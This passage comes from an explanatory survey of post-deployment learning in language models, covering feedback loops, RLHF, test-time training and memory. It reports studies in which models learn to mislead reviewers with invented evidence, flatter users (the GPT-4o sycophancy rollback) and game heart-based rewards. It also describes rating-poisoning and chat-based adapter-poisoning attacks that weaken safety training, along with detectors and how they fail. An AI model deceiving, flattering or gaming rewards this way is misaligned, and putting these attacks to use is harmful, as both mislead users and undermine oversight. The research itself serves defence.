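Here $x$ is the conversation up to the answer, $o$ is the user's next message, $y_i$ is token $i$ of the answer and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. If the user objects and this lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, $A_i$ is about −1.6, and training makes that token less likely in similar conversations. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing. Nobody has to label the messages or train a separate model to interpret them.

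The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 follow-up messages. They did this once with conversations selected for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes, and once with conversations chosen at random. Higher scores are better on every test in the table.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
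| Overall quality, rated by a language model (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding requests (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but the data was poor. Older OpenAI models wrote the answers, and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. When the researchers fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Learning from the follow-up messages instead raised the score to 46.1, although the model's score for hard maths and coding fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

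The method adapts to one person's taste much faster. In an experiment with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, a judge preferred the updated model's summaries more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style. Both the user and the judge were language models, so real people may be harder to satisfy.

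Users can be wrong about facts, such as the year a bridge opened, even though they have the final say on whether they want a shorter summary. If a user insists on a wrong date and the model accepts it in response, training will push the model towards giving that date even before a user objects. None of the tests measured this effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish benign messages from attempts at manipulation. They suggest that developers could add principles to the prompt that tell the model how to interpret feedback.

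### Learning from past attempts

A system can also learn from the results of its own work, without comments from anyone. In Dong, Ye and colleagues' *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), from Microsoft Research, the model reads transcripts of its earlier attempts and writes down general lessons. The developer then uses self-distillation to move the lessons into the weights, training the model to imitate a frozen copy of itself that has been given the lessons. The developer releases the updated model, collects new attempts and repeats the process. The developer needs the transcripts, but not a score for each attempt or access to the software in which the user ran the model.

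The researchers tested the method on two text-based puzzles without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player must cross a small grid without falling into holes. In Sokoban, the player must push a box onto a target. The table shows the percentage of new puzzles that the models solved after the first round.

| Puzzle and model | Source of experience | Experience in the context window | After training |
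|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | None | 7.5 | |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Raw transcripts | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Written lessons | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | None | 7.3 | |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | The model's own lessons | 23.8 | 31.1 |

Training on raw transcripts barely helped, so writing out the lessons was essential. The small model also learned more from its own lessons than from a larger model's, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too hard for it to use. By the third round on Frozen Lake, its responses were about 70% of their original length. Its score on an unrelated test of instruction following stayed close to the original, whereas training on answers written by the teacher clearly lowered it. This matches the earlier finding that on-policy data causes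 less forgetting.

In a puzzle game, the feedback on whether a move hit a wall or ended in a hole is always correct. Outside such games, feedback on a model's work may come from a mistaken customer or a misleading web page, and this method does not check lessons before training on them. However, the lessons are short texts, so a person could check them first.

### Approval without accuracy

Developers trained models on human judgements before they had live loops like Cursor's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions become the reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

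The researchers gave reviewers three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Reviewers could consult the passage and run the programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one based on general preferences from a public website that compares chatbots and the other on judgements of this kind of answer. For programs, they used an automatic stand-in for a hurried reviewer, which rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

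| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that reviewers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

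Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The question-answering models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty code that passed simple tests but was harder to read. A detector that recognised a planted backdoor almost perfectly did no better than chance on these errors. The models had only about 7 billion weights and are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. But the reviewers were probably more careful than most chatbot users, because the researchers paid them extra for being right.

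The best-known failure in a product began on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that stored memories of users made the problem worse in some cases. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

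OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. If training increases users' approval, an A/B test that measures approval will give a good result even if the model's answers have become less accurate.

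By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The incident is therefore good evidence that the usual checks can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings caused it.

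Meta published a more controlled test in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, and used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts from real users.

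| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts from users often come at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The most heavily trained version sometimes said it repeatedly while the user was still typing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

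Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average scores from the model that predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. But Han and colleagues found that the model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Its scores could therefore help a developer predict users' reactions without showing whether the answers were true.

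Later experiments measured false claims more directly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested how often Llama 3 8B claimed that something had a desirable feature. Before RLHF, it did so in 11.8% of cases where the feature was absent and 20.9% of cases where the model could not determine whether the feature was present. RLHF increased both rates, and the increase was significantly larger when the truth was unknown. The model should have abstained in these cases, so training on approval can undo the training described in the previous section.

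In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), models competed for simulated customers, voters and social media users. Small gains in success came with sharp increases in deception and disinformation. Simulated audiences may be easier to fool than real ones, but the result only requires that false claims sometimes work, even if nobody wants the model to lie.

Developers may be able to keep training models on people's reactions if they also reward how the model obtained them. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that a reward based only on how far a reader's beliefs shifted substantially increased misconduct, including invented facts. Some of the inventions were deliberate deception and others were ordinary hallucinations. But the combination of a better starting model, explicit guidance on acceptable strategies and a reward that included conduct made the model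 both better behaved and more persuasive.

### Poisoned ratings

The users in these studies gave honest reactions. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines an attack by a dishonest user who controls only his prompts and ratings. He can't write the model's answers or see the training data. A rating can reinforce only something the model has said, so he uses prompts that lead the model to give a false answer some of the time. He then upvotes the false answers, downvotes the true ones, and waits for the developer to train on the ratings.

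Two common training methods use such ratings. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs in which one answer is better:

$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,(r(x,y)-z_0)\big)\big],\qquad L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big)\big]$$

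Here $r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ measures how much more likely answer $y$ is now than in the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The rating $f$ is 1 or −1, $z_0$ is a baseline that reflects the model's overall drift, $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the better and worse answers. Like the formula for pretraining, neither formula has a term for whether an answer is true.

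In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion weights, with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public feedback dataset. They then asked the model about the target subject without using any of the attacker's prompts. The multiple-choice questions had two options.

| What the attacker promoted | False option chosen before | False option chosen after | Effect on open-ended answers |
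|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 5% | 51% to 65% | Little |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Little |
| Insecure code | Not reported | 53% | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

For the invented animal, the model chose the falsehood 51% of the time after the basic attack and 65% of the time when the attacker's prompts also included the question he wanted to influence. Random choice would give 50%, so the basic attack left the model with no real preference between truth and falsehood, and the stronger one gave it a moderate preference for the falsehood. In both cases, the model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed about the same, so a regression test of that kind would not reveal the damage.

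### Why the number of poisoned ratings mattered

A few dishonest ratings can influence a model even when honest ratings far outnumber them. Hillel and colleagues varied the numbers of both in the experiment with financial news. The effect became statistically significant with about 100 poisoned examples. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false option 73% of the time, up from 34% before training.

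Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is about other subjects and pushes it in unrelated directions. A thousand ratings of recipes and holiday plans contain no information about the stock market, so they don't cancel the attack. The simple model of memory in the section on further training predicts the same result. Researchers have reported a similar pattern for poisoned documents in pretraining. Honest ratings should help if they concern the same question, but an attacker can choose a subject that few other people ask about.

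The share of poisoned examples can still matter when a company trains on only a sample of its ratings. If it collects ten million ratings and trains on a random 100,000, an attacker who submitted 100 can expect only one to be included, whereas all 100 would be included if the company used every rating. The experiment covers only the case where every rating is used, and with far fewer ratings than a large chatbot receives.

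Users rarely press rating buttons, which gives an attacker's ratings more weight. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand replies, 200 hearts from one person match the number given to about 200,000 ordinary replies. Han and colleagues also raised the share of replies with hearts in their training examples to 10%. They did little filtering, keeping adversarial examples and relying on the safety reward to limit the harm.

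### How far the attack reaches

The factual attacks mostly failed on open questions, which are what most people ask a chatbot. With 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. When the researchers used 10,000 examples and poisoned half of them, it gave false answers 16% of the time. That required 5,000 poisoned examples instead of 200, and nearly all developers would notice if half of their feedback came from an attack.

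The model could store the false facts in its weights. When the researchers let the attacker write training examples directly, which an ordinary user can't do, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open questions. The ordinary user's attack was weaker because he could reinforce the claim only through his own artificial prompts, and most of what the model learned from them did not carry over to plain questions.

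Insecure code was the important exception, since 200 poisoned examples were enough to affect most open-ended answers. The model could already write both secure and insecure versions of the code, so the ratings only had to change which one it tended to write, whereas facts about an invented animal were new to it. So an attacker might find it easier to revive an outdated fact or a popular myth than to introduce a new falsehood, but the experiments don't test this.

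The training method also made a large difference. With DPO and the same 200 poisoned examples, the figures were 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those of KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51%, and their wording doesn't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase. The DPO result suggests that the weakness is not limited to KTO, but not that the two methods are equally vulnerable.

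No one has shown that the attack works on a commercial chatbot. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials when the researchers used the attacker's prompts, so an attacker could get false answers from a leading model to use in poisoned ratings. But the researchers could not train GPT-5 on those ratings, and they don't know what filters its developer uses. The trained models were small, the subjects were few, and the main experiments included no defence.

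### Limiting any one user's influence

Developers could limit how many ratings from each account enter training, so that an attacker who needs 200 would have to open many accounts. They could also look for coordinated ratings, such as a burst of new accounts that all promote the same unusual claim. Both measures make sense given how much the number of poisoned examples mattered, but there is no direct evidence that either works, and the nearest results come from other training methods.

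*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) offers a mathematical guarantee for its own method, which adjusts a model over several rounds according to users' preferences. If an attacker controls $m$ preferences in each round, the probability that he changes the final model is at most

$$\frac{(2m+1)\,b}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}$$

where $s$ is the number of users and $b$ is the number of rounds. With a million users and ten rounds, an attacker who controls one preference per round has at most a 1.2% chance of changing the result. With 100, the limit rises to about 80%, which is hardly a guarantee. If each account has one vote per round, $m$ is simply the number of accounts the attacker controls.

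Honest users provide protection here, unlike in the KTO experiment. A vote can change the outcome of a comparison only if the result is very close, and close results become rarer as more people vote. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the system, but it does not apply to KTO or DPO, where every rated answer directly adjusts the weights.

Another approach divides the ratings among several models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) splits the preference data into 20 parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on every token. The researchers assumed a stronger attacker than an ordinary user, one who could manipulate 10% of the preference data. Voting helped most for a model with 1 billion weights and one target company, where it reduced the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. A 2-billion-weight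 model from Google was harder to attack even without voting, but also benefited from it.

This defence would probably work better if developers put all the ratings from one account in the same part, because a single account could then influence only one of the 20 votes. An attacker with many accounts could still get ratings into most of the parts. Running 20 models for every token would also be expensive for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, though a developer could use the vote to screen an update and release only one model.

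Filtering the content of conversations takes fewer resources, but when Han and colleagues tried to remove examples that taught the chatbot not to refuse dangerous requests, a simple safety classifier helped only marginally. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* depends on users rating claims that they put into the prompt themselves. A more specific filter might exclude those ratings, but it would also discard honest corrections, which users usually make in the same way.

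## Updating the weights during a conversation

Test-time learning changes a model's weights between one message and the next, using only the text the model receives. By contrast, even Cursor's fastest loop takes more than an hour to turn users' reactions into a new version of a model. Test-time learning could help a model adjust to a specialist subject that has no prepared training data. But the user chooses the training text, and nobody has time to check what the model learns from it.

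### Learning from the question itself

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, introduced TLM, a method that trains a model on users' questions without needing the answers. It first measures how poorly the model predicts a question, using a quantity called perplexity:

$$\mathcal P(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

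Here $x$ is a question of $T$ tokens. At a perplexity of 20, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. TLM skips questions below a threshold $\mathcal P_0$, which the researchers set at about 20, and gives the others a weight that grows with perplexity:

$$S(x)=\begin{cases}\lambda\,\mathcal P(x)/\mathcal P_0 & \text{if } \mathcal P(x)>\mathcal P_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

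The constant $\lambda$ is 0.1, so a question with a perplexity of 60 counts about three times as much as one just above the threshold. TLM then takes one training step on an adapter $\Delta\theta$, leaving the original weights $\theta$ fixed, to push down

$$S(x)\,\mathcal P(x;\,\theta+\Delta\theta)$$

This makes the question more predictable, but users want better answers. Hu and colleagues argue that the two are linked. For a small step of size $\eta$,

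$$\log P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\approx\log P_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)+\eta\,\big\langle\nabla\log P(x),\,\nabla\log P(y\mid x)\big\rangle$$

The product in angle brackets compares the change to the weights that would make the question $x$ more likely with the change that would make the answer $y$ more likely. If they point in similar directions, learning the question also makes the answer more probable. On Llama 3.1 8B, the product was zero or positive in 98.75% of batches of questions with correct answers. However, the formula holds for any answer, so a wrong answer that uses the same vocabulary may also become more probable.

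The table shows how much the wording of Llama 3 8B's answers overlapped with reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the offline setting, the model adapts to the set of questions before the test. In the online setting, it updates once every 100 questions as it answers them, which is closer to real use.

| Subject | No update | TLM, offline | TLM, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
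| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

The paper claims a gain of at least 20% on specialist subjects, but Llama 2 13B improved by only 16% on finance. Llama 3 8B gained just 5% to 6% on medicine and finance when it was updated online.

Overlap in wording is also a poor measure of accuracy, because an answer with the right terms and the wrong date can score almost as well as a correct one. Part of the gain may therefore come from adopting the style of the reference answers. On reasoning tests, the researchers counted exact matches instead. Llama 3.2 3B's score rose from 77.6% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while Qwen2.5 7B's rose only from 83.8% to 84.2%.

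### Rewarding the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used reinforcement learning on questions without known answers. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to each question and treats the most common one, $\hat y$, as correct:

$$r(y_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i=\hat y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three mathematics tests and GPQA, the set of difficult science questions.

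| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| AMC | 35.6 | 68.1 | 23.3 | 32.3 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 | 30.8 | 34.1 |

On MATH-500, Qwen did almost as well as when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. But they ran 80 rounds of training on the AIME questions, using eight powerful processors. This is closer to practicing repeatedly on a full set of test questions without the answers than to learning from a chat.

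Rewarding answers that match the model's most common answer can work even when that answer is wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the most common one, so they correctly received no reward.

### How a shared error grows

This protection disappears when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the right answer is 12, but nine of ten samples give 7 and the tenth gives 12. Voting rewards the nine wrong samples and not the correct one, so every reward is wrong. Under GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, each 7 gets an advantage of about 0.33 and the 12 gets −3. Training then pushes the model away from 12, and the next vote favors 7 even more.

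Samples are likely to agree on a popular myth because the training text repeats it, so agreement doesn't prove that an answer is true. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that voting discards every minority answer, even when the majority reflects a systematic bias.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong. This should remove some of the noise from narrow majorities, but it would still reward a widely shared myth. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks answers with external tools, which can overturn a popular error. This suits calculations better than historical claims, which the system would need a reliable source to check. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that researchers have lacked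 a formal account of when majority votes are reliable.

TLM can reinforce an error without any vote. If a user wrongly writes that the Lindholm bridge opened in 1978, training on the message makes that date more probable. If the model has already learned the correct date, it may assign the message a low probability, which would lead TLM to give the message extra weight. The same problem arises when developers select factual claims by how improbable the model rates them. Hu and colleagues did not test TLM on false statements.

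### Models that write their own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a passage, lists its implications and trains an adapter on the list. The method, called SEAL, also teaches the model to write more useful lists. The model writes several lists for each passage, and the researchers train a separate copy of the model on each. They then test the copies on questions about the passage and reinforce the list that improved the answers most.

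SEAL was tested on Qwen2.5-7B with passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage.

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
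| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, as with the disaster articles. Most of SEAL's gain came from restating the facts in a form the model could learn. But as the researchers added passages one after another, the model gradually forgot the earlier ones.

SEAL needs reference questions for every passage to teach a model to write its own training data, and testing each list the model writes takes 30 to 45 seconds. The reference answers come from the passage, so if the passage is false, SEAL could reward the model for learning the falsehood and working out its consequences.

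### Memory weights that change while the model reads

TLM and SEAL change models that were designed to stay fixed. *Titans* (2025) describes models with a separate memory network whose weights are meant to change during use. An attention component handles recent text, while the memory network stores older information in its weights. The memory network measures how surprising new text is by the gradient, which is the change the text would make to the network's weights. *Titans* reports that its models can work with more than two million tokens of context.

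*Titans Revisited* (2025) found the original Titans results hard to reproduce because the Titans paper came without code and left several design choices unclear. *ATLAS* (2025), which proposes a related memory, uses the term "test time memorization" because a model typically retains no new knowledge or skill once its memory is cleared.

*Nested Learning* (2025) presents Hope, a model that combines a self-modifying version of Titans with several memories that update at different speeds. A fast memory can follow the current text while a slower one keeps older information. Hope reduced forgetting in the tasks tested, but the paper says that forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to discard some information.

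*Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) connects this design to hallucination, but its system stores earlier prompts and replies as text rather than changing any weights. The main experiments on TLM, TTRL and SEAL did not measure hallucination separately. SEAL's results come closest. They show that the model answered more factual questions correctly, but not whether it also guessed more often about subjects outside the passages, as models sometimes do after learning new facts.

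### Poisoning the adapter through chat

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, tested whether an ordinary user could use a model's own updates to weaken its safety training. They built a simulated chat service that used TLM to train an adapter on each user message and kept the adapter until the session ended. The attacker could send messages and read replies, but could not see the weights or change them directly.

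The researchers prepared 100 conversations, each with eleven messages followed by a harmful request. They gave the same user messages to each model with updates on and with updates off, and never trained on the final request. Another language model judged whether the reply complied. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, first with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, and then with ten random samples, where a request succeeded if at least one sample complied.

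| Model | Greedy, updates off | Greedy, updates on | Best of ten, updates off | Best of ten, updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59 | 72 | 67 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 63 | 69 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 31 | 20 | 51 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13 | 23 | 19 | 43 |

Updating the weights raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 13 percentage points with greedy decoding and 22.25 points with ten samples. Llama and Gemma resisted most of the attacks when their weights were fixed, but with ten samples, updating the weights more than doubled their failure rates.

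To find out whether the training text or the updating itself caused this, the researchers replaced the training text but kept the attacker's messages to the models the same. The table gives success rates averaged over the four models.

| Text used for updates | Greedy | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.25 | 43.75 |
| The attacker's messages | 47.25 | 66.00 |
| Harmless text on the same topic | 33.75 | 43.50 |
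| Harmful text on another topic | 34.50 | 48.25 |
| Harmless text on another topic | 31.75 | 43.50 |

The extra risk almost disappeared with each of the three replacements, although results for individual models differed by up to 11 points from those without updates. Updating alone therefore can't explain the increase. The attack depended on training text that was both harmful and about the final request.

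The damage was also narrow. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B only the final request, without the earlier conversation, the updated adapter raised the best-of-ten success rate from 5% to 35%. But on requests from the other 99 conversations, the updates raised the greedy success rate only from 1% to 2.1%.

### Other attacks on test-time learning

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that voting also strengthens whatever a model already tends to do with harmful requests. When they mixed harmful prompts into the mathematics questions used for TTRL, models that usually refused mostly became safer, but a small Qwen model went from complying with 82% of one set of prompts to 94%. The harmful prompts also reduced the gains in mathematics in all five models.

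Rewarding the model for following harmless instructions could also weaken safety, because it made the model more willing to follow harmful ones. Khattar and colleagues then tried a filter that gave rewards only when the majority answer was a number. The filter worked in one test with ordinary harmful prompts but failed against prompts designed to exploit the voting rule.

In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) studied systems that discard their updates after every reply. When an attacker could supply training examples, the models complied with about 95% of harmful requests at least once in ten attempts. Without such examples, training a model on the harmful request itself raised that share from 4% to 17% on average, although it barely changed for the largest models.

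They found no company offering a dedicated service for test-time learning, so they also tried the attack through a commercial fine-tuning service. The attack worked there on a model with 120 billion weights and cost less than two dollars. Feng and colleagues' attacker had much less access and could only chat with the model.

### Screening messages or inspecting the adapter

A provider can check messages before the model learns from them, or check the adapter afterwards. Feng and colleagues tried both. To screen messages, they gave each one to Qwen3Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, and ended the session at the first warning. Qwen3Guard flagged all 100 attacks before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh messages.

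This result is encouraging, but the researchers reported no false-alarm rate. The filter would be much less useful if it also ended many harmless conversations about medicine or computer security. An attacker might try to avoid the filter by leaving out openly harmful text, but then the updates may not help him. In two other published attacks that left out such text, turning on updates did not consistently help the attacker.

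To check the adapter, they used a detector that Antonelli and colleagues had developed. It measures how much an update lowers the perplexity of harmful answers to 100 secret test questions. If $D_i$ is the drop for question $i$, the detector calculates

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}(D_i)}{\text{std}(D_i)}$$

and flags the update when $d$ exceeds a threshold. In the original tests, it caught every attack and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless updates. Against Feng and colleagues' attack on Qwen3-8B, it flagged none of the 100 sessions, including the 73 in which the model gave a harmful answer.

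The detector looks for a similar drop in perplexity across many harmful answers, but this attack mainly affected one request. Suppose an update lowers the perplexity of one answer by 40 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The mean drop is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 4, so $d$ is only 0.1, below the threshold of 0.77.

A detector that checked each update separately flagged 80% of attacks at its original threshold, but also 81% of ordinary conversations. After the researchers adjusted the threshold to limit false alarms, it flagged no attacks and no ordinary conversations. Screening messages is therefore the better-supported defence, although the evidence for it comes from one set of attacks that were not designed to evade it.

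### What resetting the adapter leaves open

If the provider deletes the adapter at the end of each session, a poisoned update can't reach other users or the attacker's next session. This is a major advantage over training on pooled ratings. Deletion also removes any false facts the adapter learned by accident.

However, a reset comes too late for an attack that succeeds within a session. Even resetting after every reply didn't prevent Antonelli and colleagues' attacks, because the harmful training and the harmful answer happened in the same request. An assistant that works on a project for several days could also carry a false claim through many tasks before anyone resets it.

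The transcript can also preserve some of the damage. Feng and colleagues restored Qwen3-8B's original weights but kept the conversation from a session with updates. With ten samples, the attack succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 67% when the conversation came from a session without updates. The success rate with greedy decoding barely changed. To undo the effect fully, a provider may therefore have to delete the adapter, the conversation, and any saved text that outlasts the session.

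The tested service learned only from the user's messages. If it also trained on web pages or shared documents that it read during a session, an outsider might be able to use them to influence the answers an innocent user receives. Resetting the adapter would protect the next session, but rereading the same page could poison the adapter again.

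## Stored memories and retrieved documents

A system can also learn without changing its weights, by saving text and later placing it in the model's context window. The text may come from a company's documents, notes about a user, or lessons that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser) has drawn from its own work. Most of what current products learn after release is stored this way. Saved text is inexpensive to use and easy to correct, but it is also easy to tamper with, because a single web page or message may be enough to plant a false claim.

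### How retrieval works

A retrieval system prepares its documents in advance. It cuts them into passages, and a separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system turns it into an embedding $q$ as well and compares it with each passage's embedding $d$, usually by cosine similarity:

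$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{\langle q,d\rangle}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

The top of the fraction measures how much the two lists point in the same direction, and the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. For example, if each list had only two numbers, a question at $(3,4)$ would have a similarity of 0.96 to a passage at $(4,3)$ and 0.80 to one at $(0,5)$. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. The system puts the few most similar passages into the context window with the question, and the model uses them to write its answer.

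The search selects documents only by how closely they resemble the question. A shop's old refund policy resembles a question about refunds as closely as the new policy does, so the search may return either unless someone deletes the old one.

Retrieval helps mainly by letting a model answer more questions. Wei and colleagues' figures imply that the TruthRL version of Llama answered 55% of questions without retrieved documents and 76% with them, while the share of its answers that were wrong fell only from about 30% to 26%.

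A model can also fail to use a good passage. In the experiment with disaster articles, the model sometimes left out details even with the correct article in its context window. A model may also give an older answer stored in its weights while citing the new passage. A developer can check for this by removing the passage and generating the answer again. If the answer stays the same, the passage had no effect. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) built this check into an assistant's memory so that it would drop citations that made no difference. Without the check, the assistant's score for citing the right evidence fell from 0.79 to 0.58, but generating the extra answers took more computation than any other part of the system.

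### What an assistant saves about its user

Persistent memory works similarly, except that the system writes the documents itself. It reads each message, saves a short note of anything worth keeping, and inserts the relevant notes into later conversations. According to Microsoft (2026), assistants save preferences, details of past projects, and standing instructions, such as to always cite sources.

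Hossain and colleagues tested several kinds of memory on 480 simulated histories of 12 to 20 turns. About seven in ten events contained no preference, so a system that saved something every time would store mostly noise. A judge preferred the replies of an assistant that kept the full history to those of one with no memory in 58.7% of cases. For an assistant whose memory was always correct, the figure was 82.4%. Taking 50% as no benefit, keeping the full history gave only about a quarter of the benefit of a correct memory.

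Some of the rest is lost when memories become outdated. For example, an engineer who asked for detailed technical explanations may move into management and want short summaries. An assistant that relied on a static summary of its user followed only 62.8% of such changes. One that relied on the most recent statement followed 85.7%, but it also wrongly updated its memory in 41.2% of the cases where the user had been sarcastic, made a typo or given only a weak hint.

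### Lessons that an agent writes for itself

One method in the section on users' reactions turned an agent's experience into written lessons and then trained the weights on them. The lessons can also stay as text, as in *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same model in three roles. The generator attempts a task using the existing notes and marks which of them helped or misled it. The reflector reads the attempt and works out what went right or wrong. The curator turns these conclusions into short entries, which ordinary software adds to the notes. Each entry has its own label and counts of how often it helped and how often it did harm.

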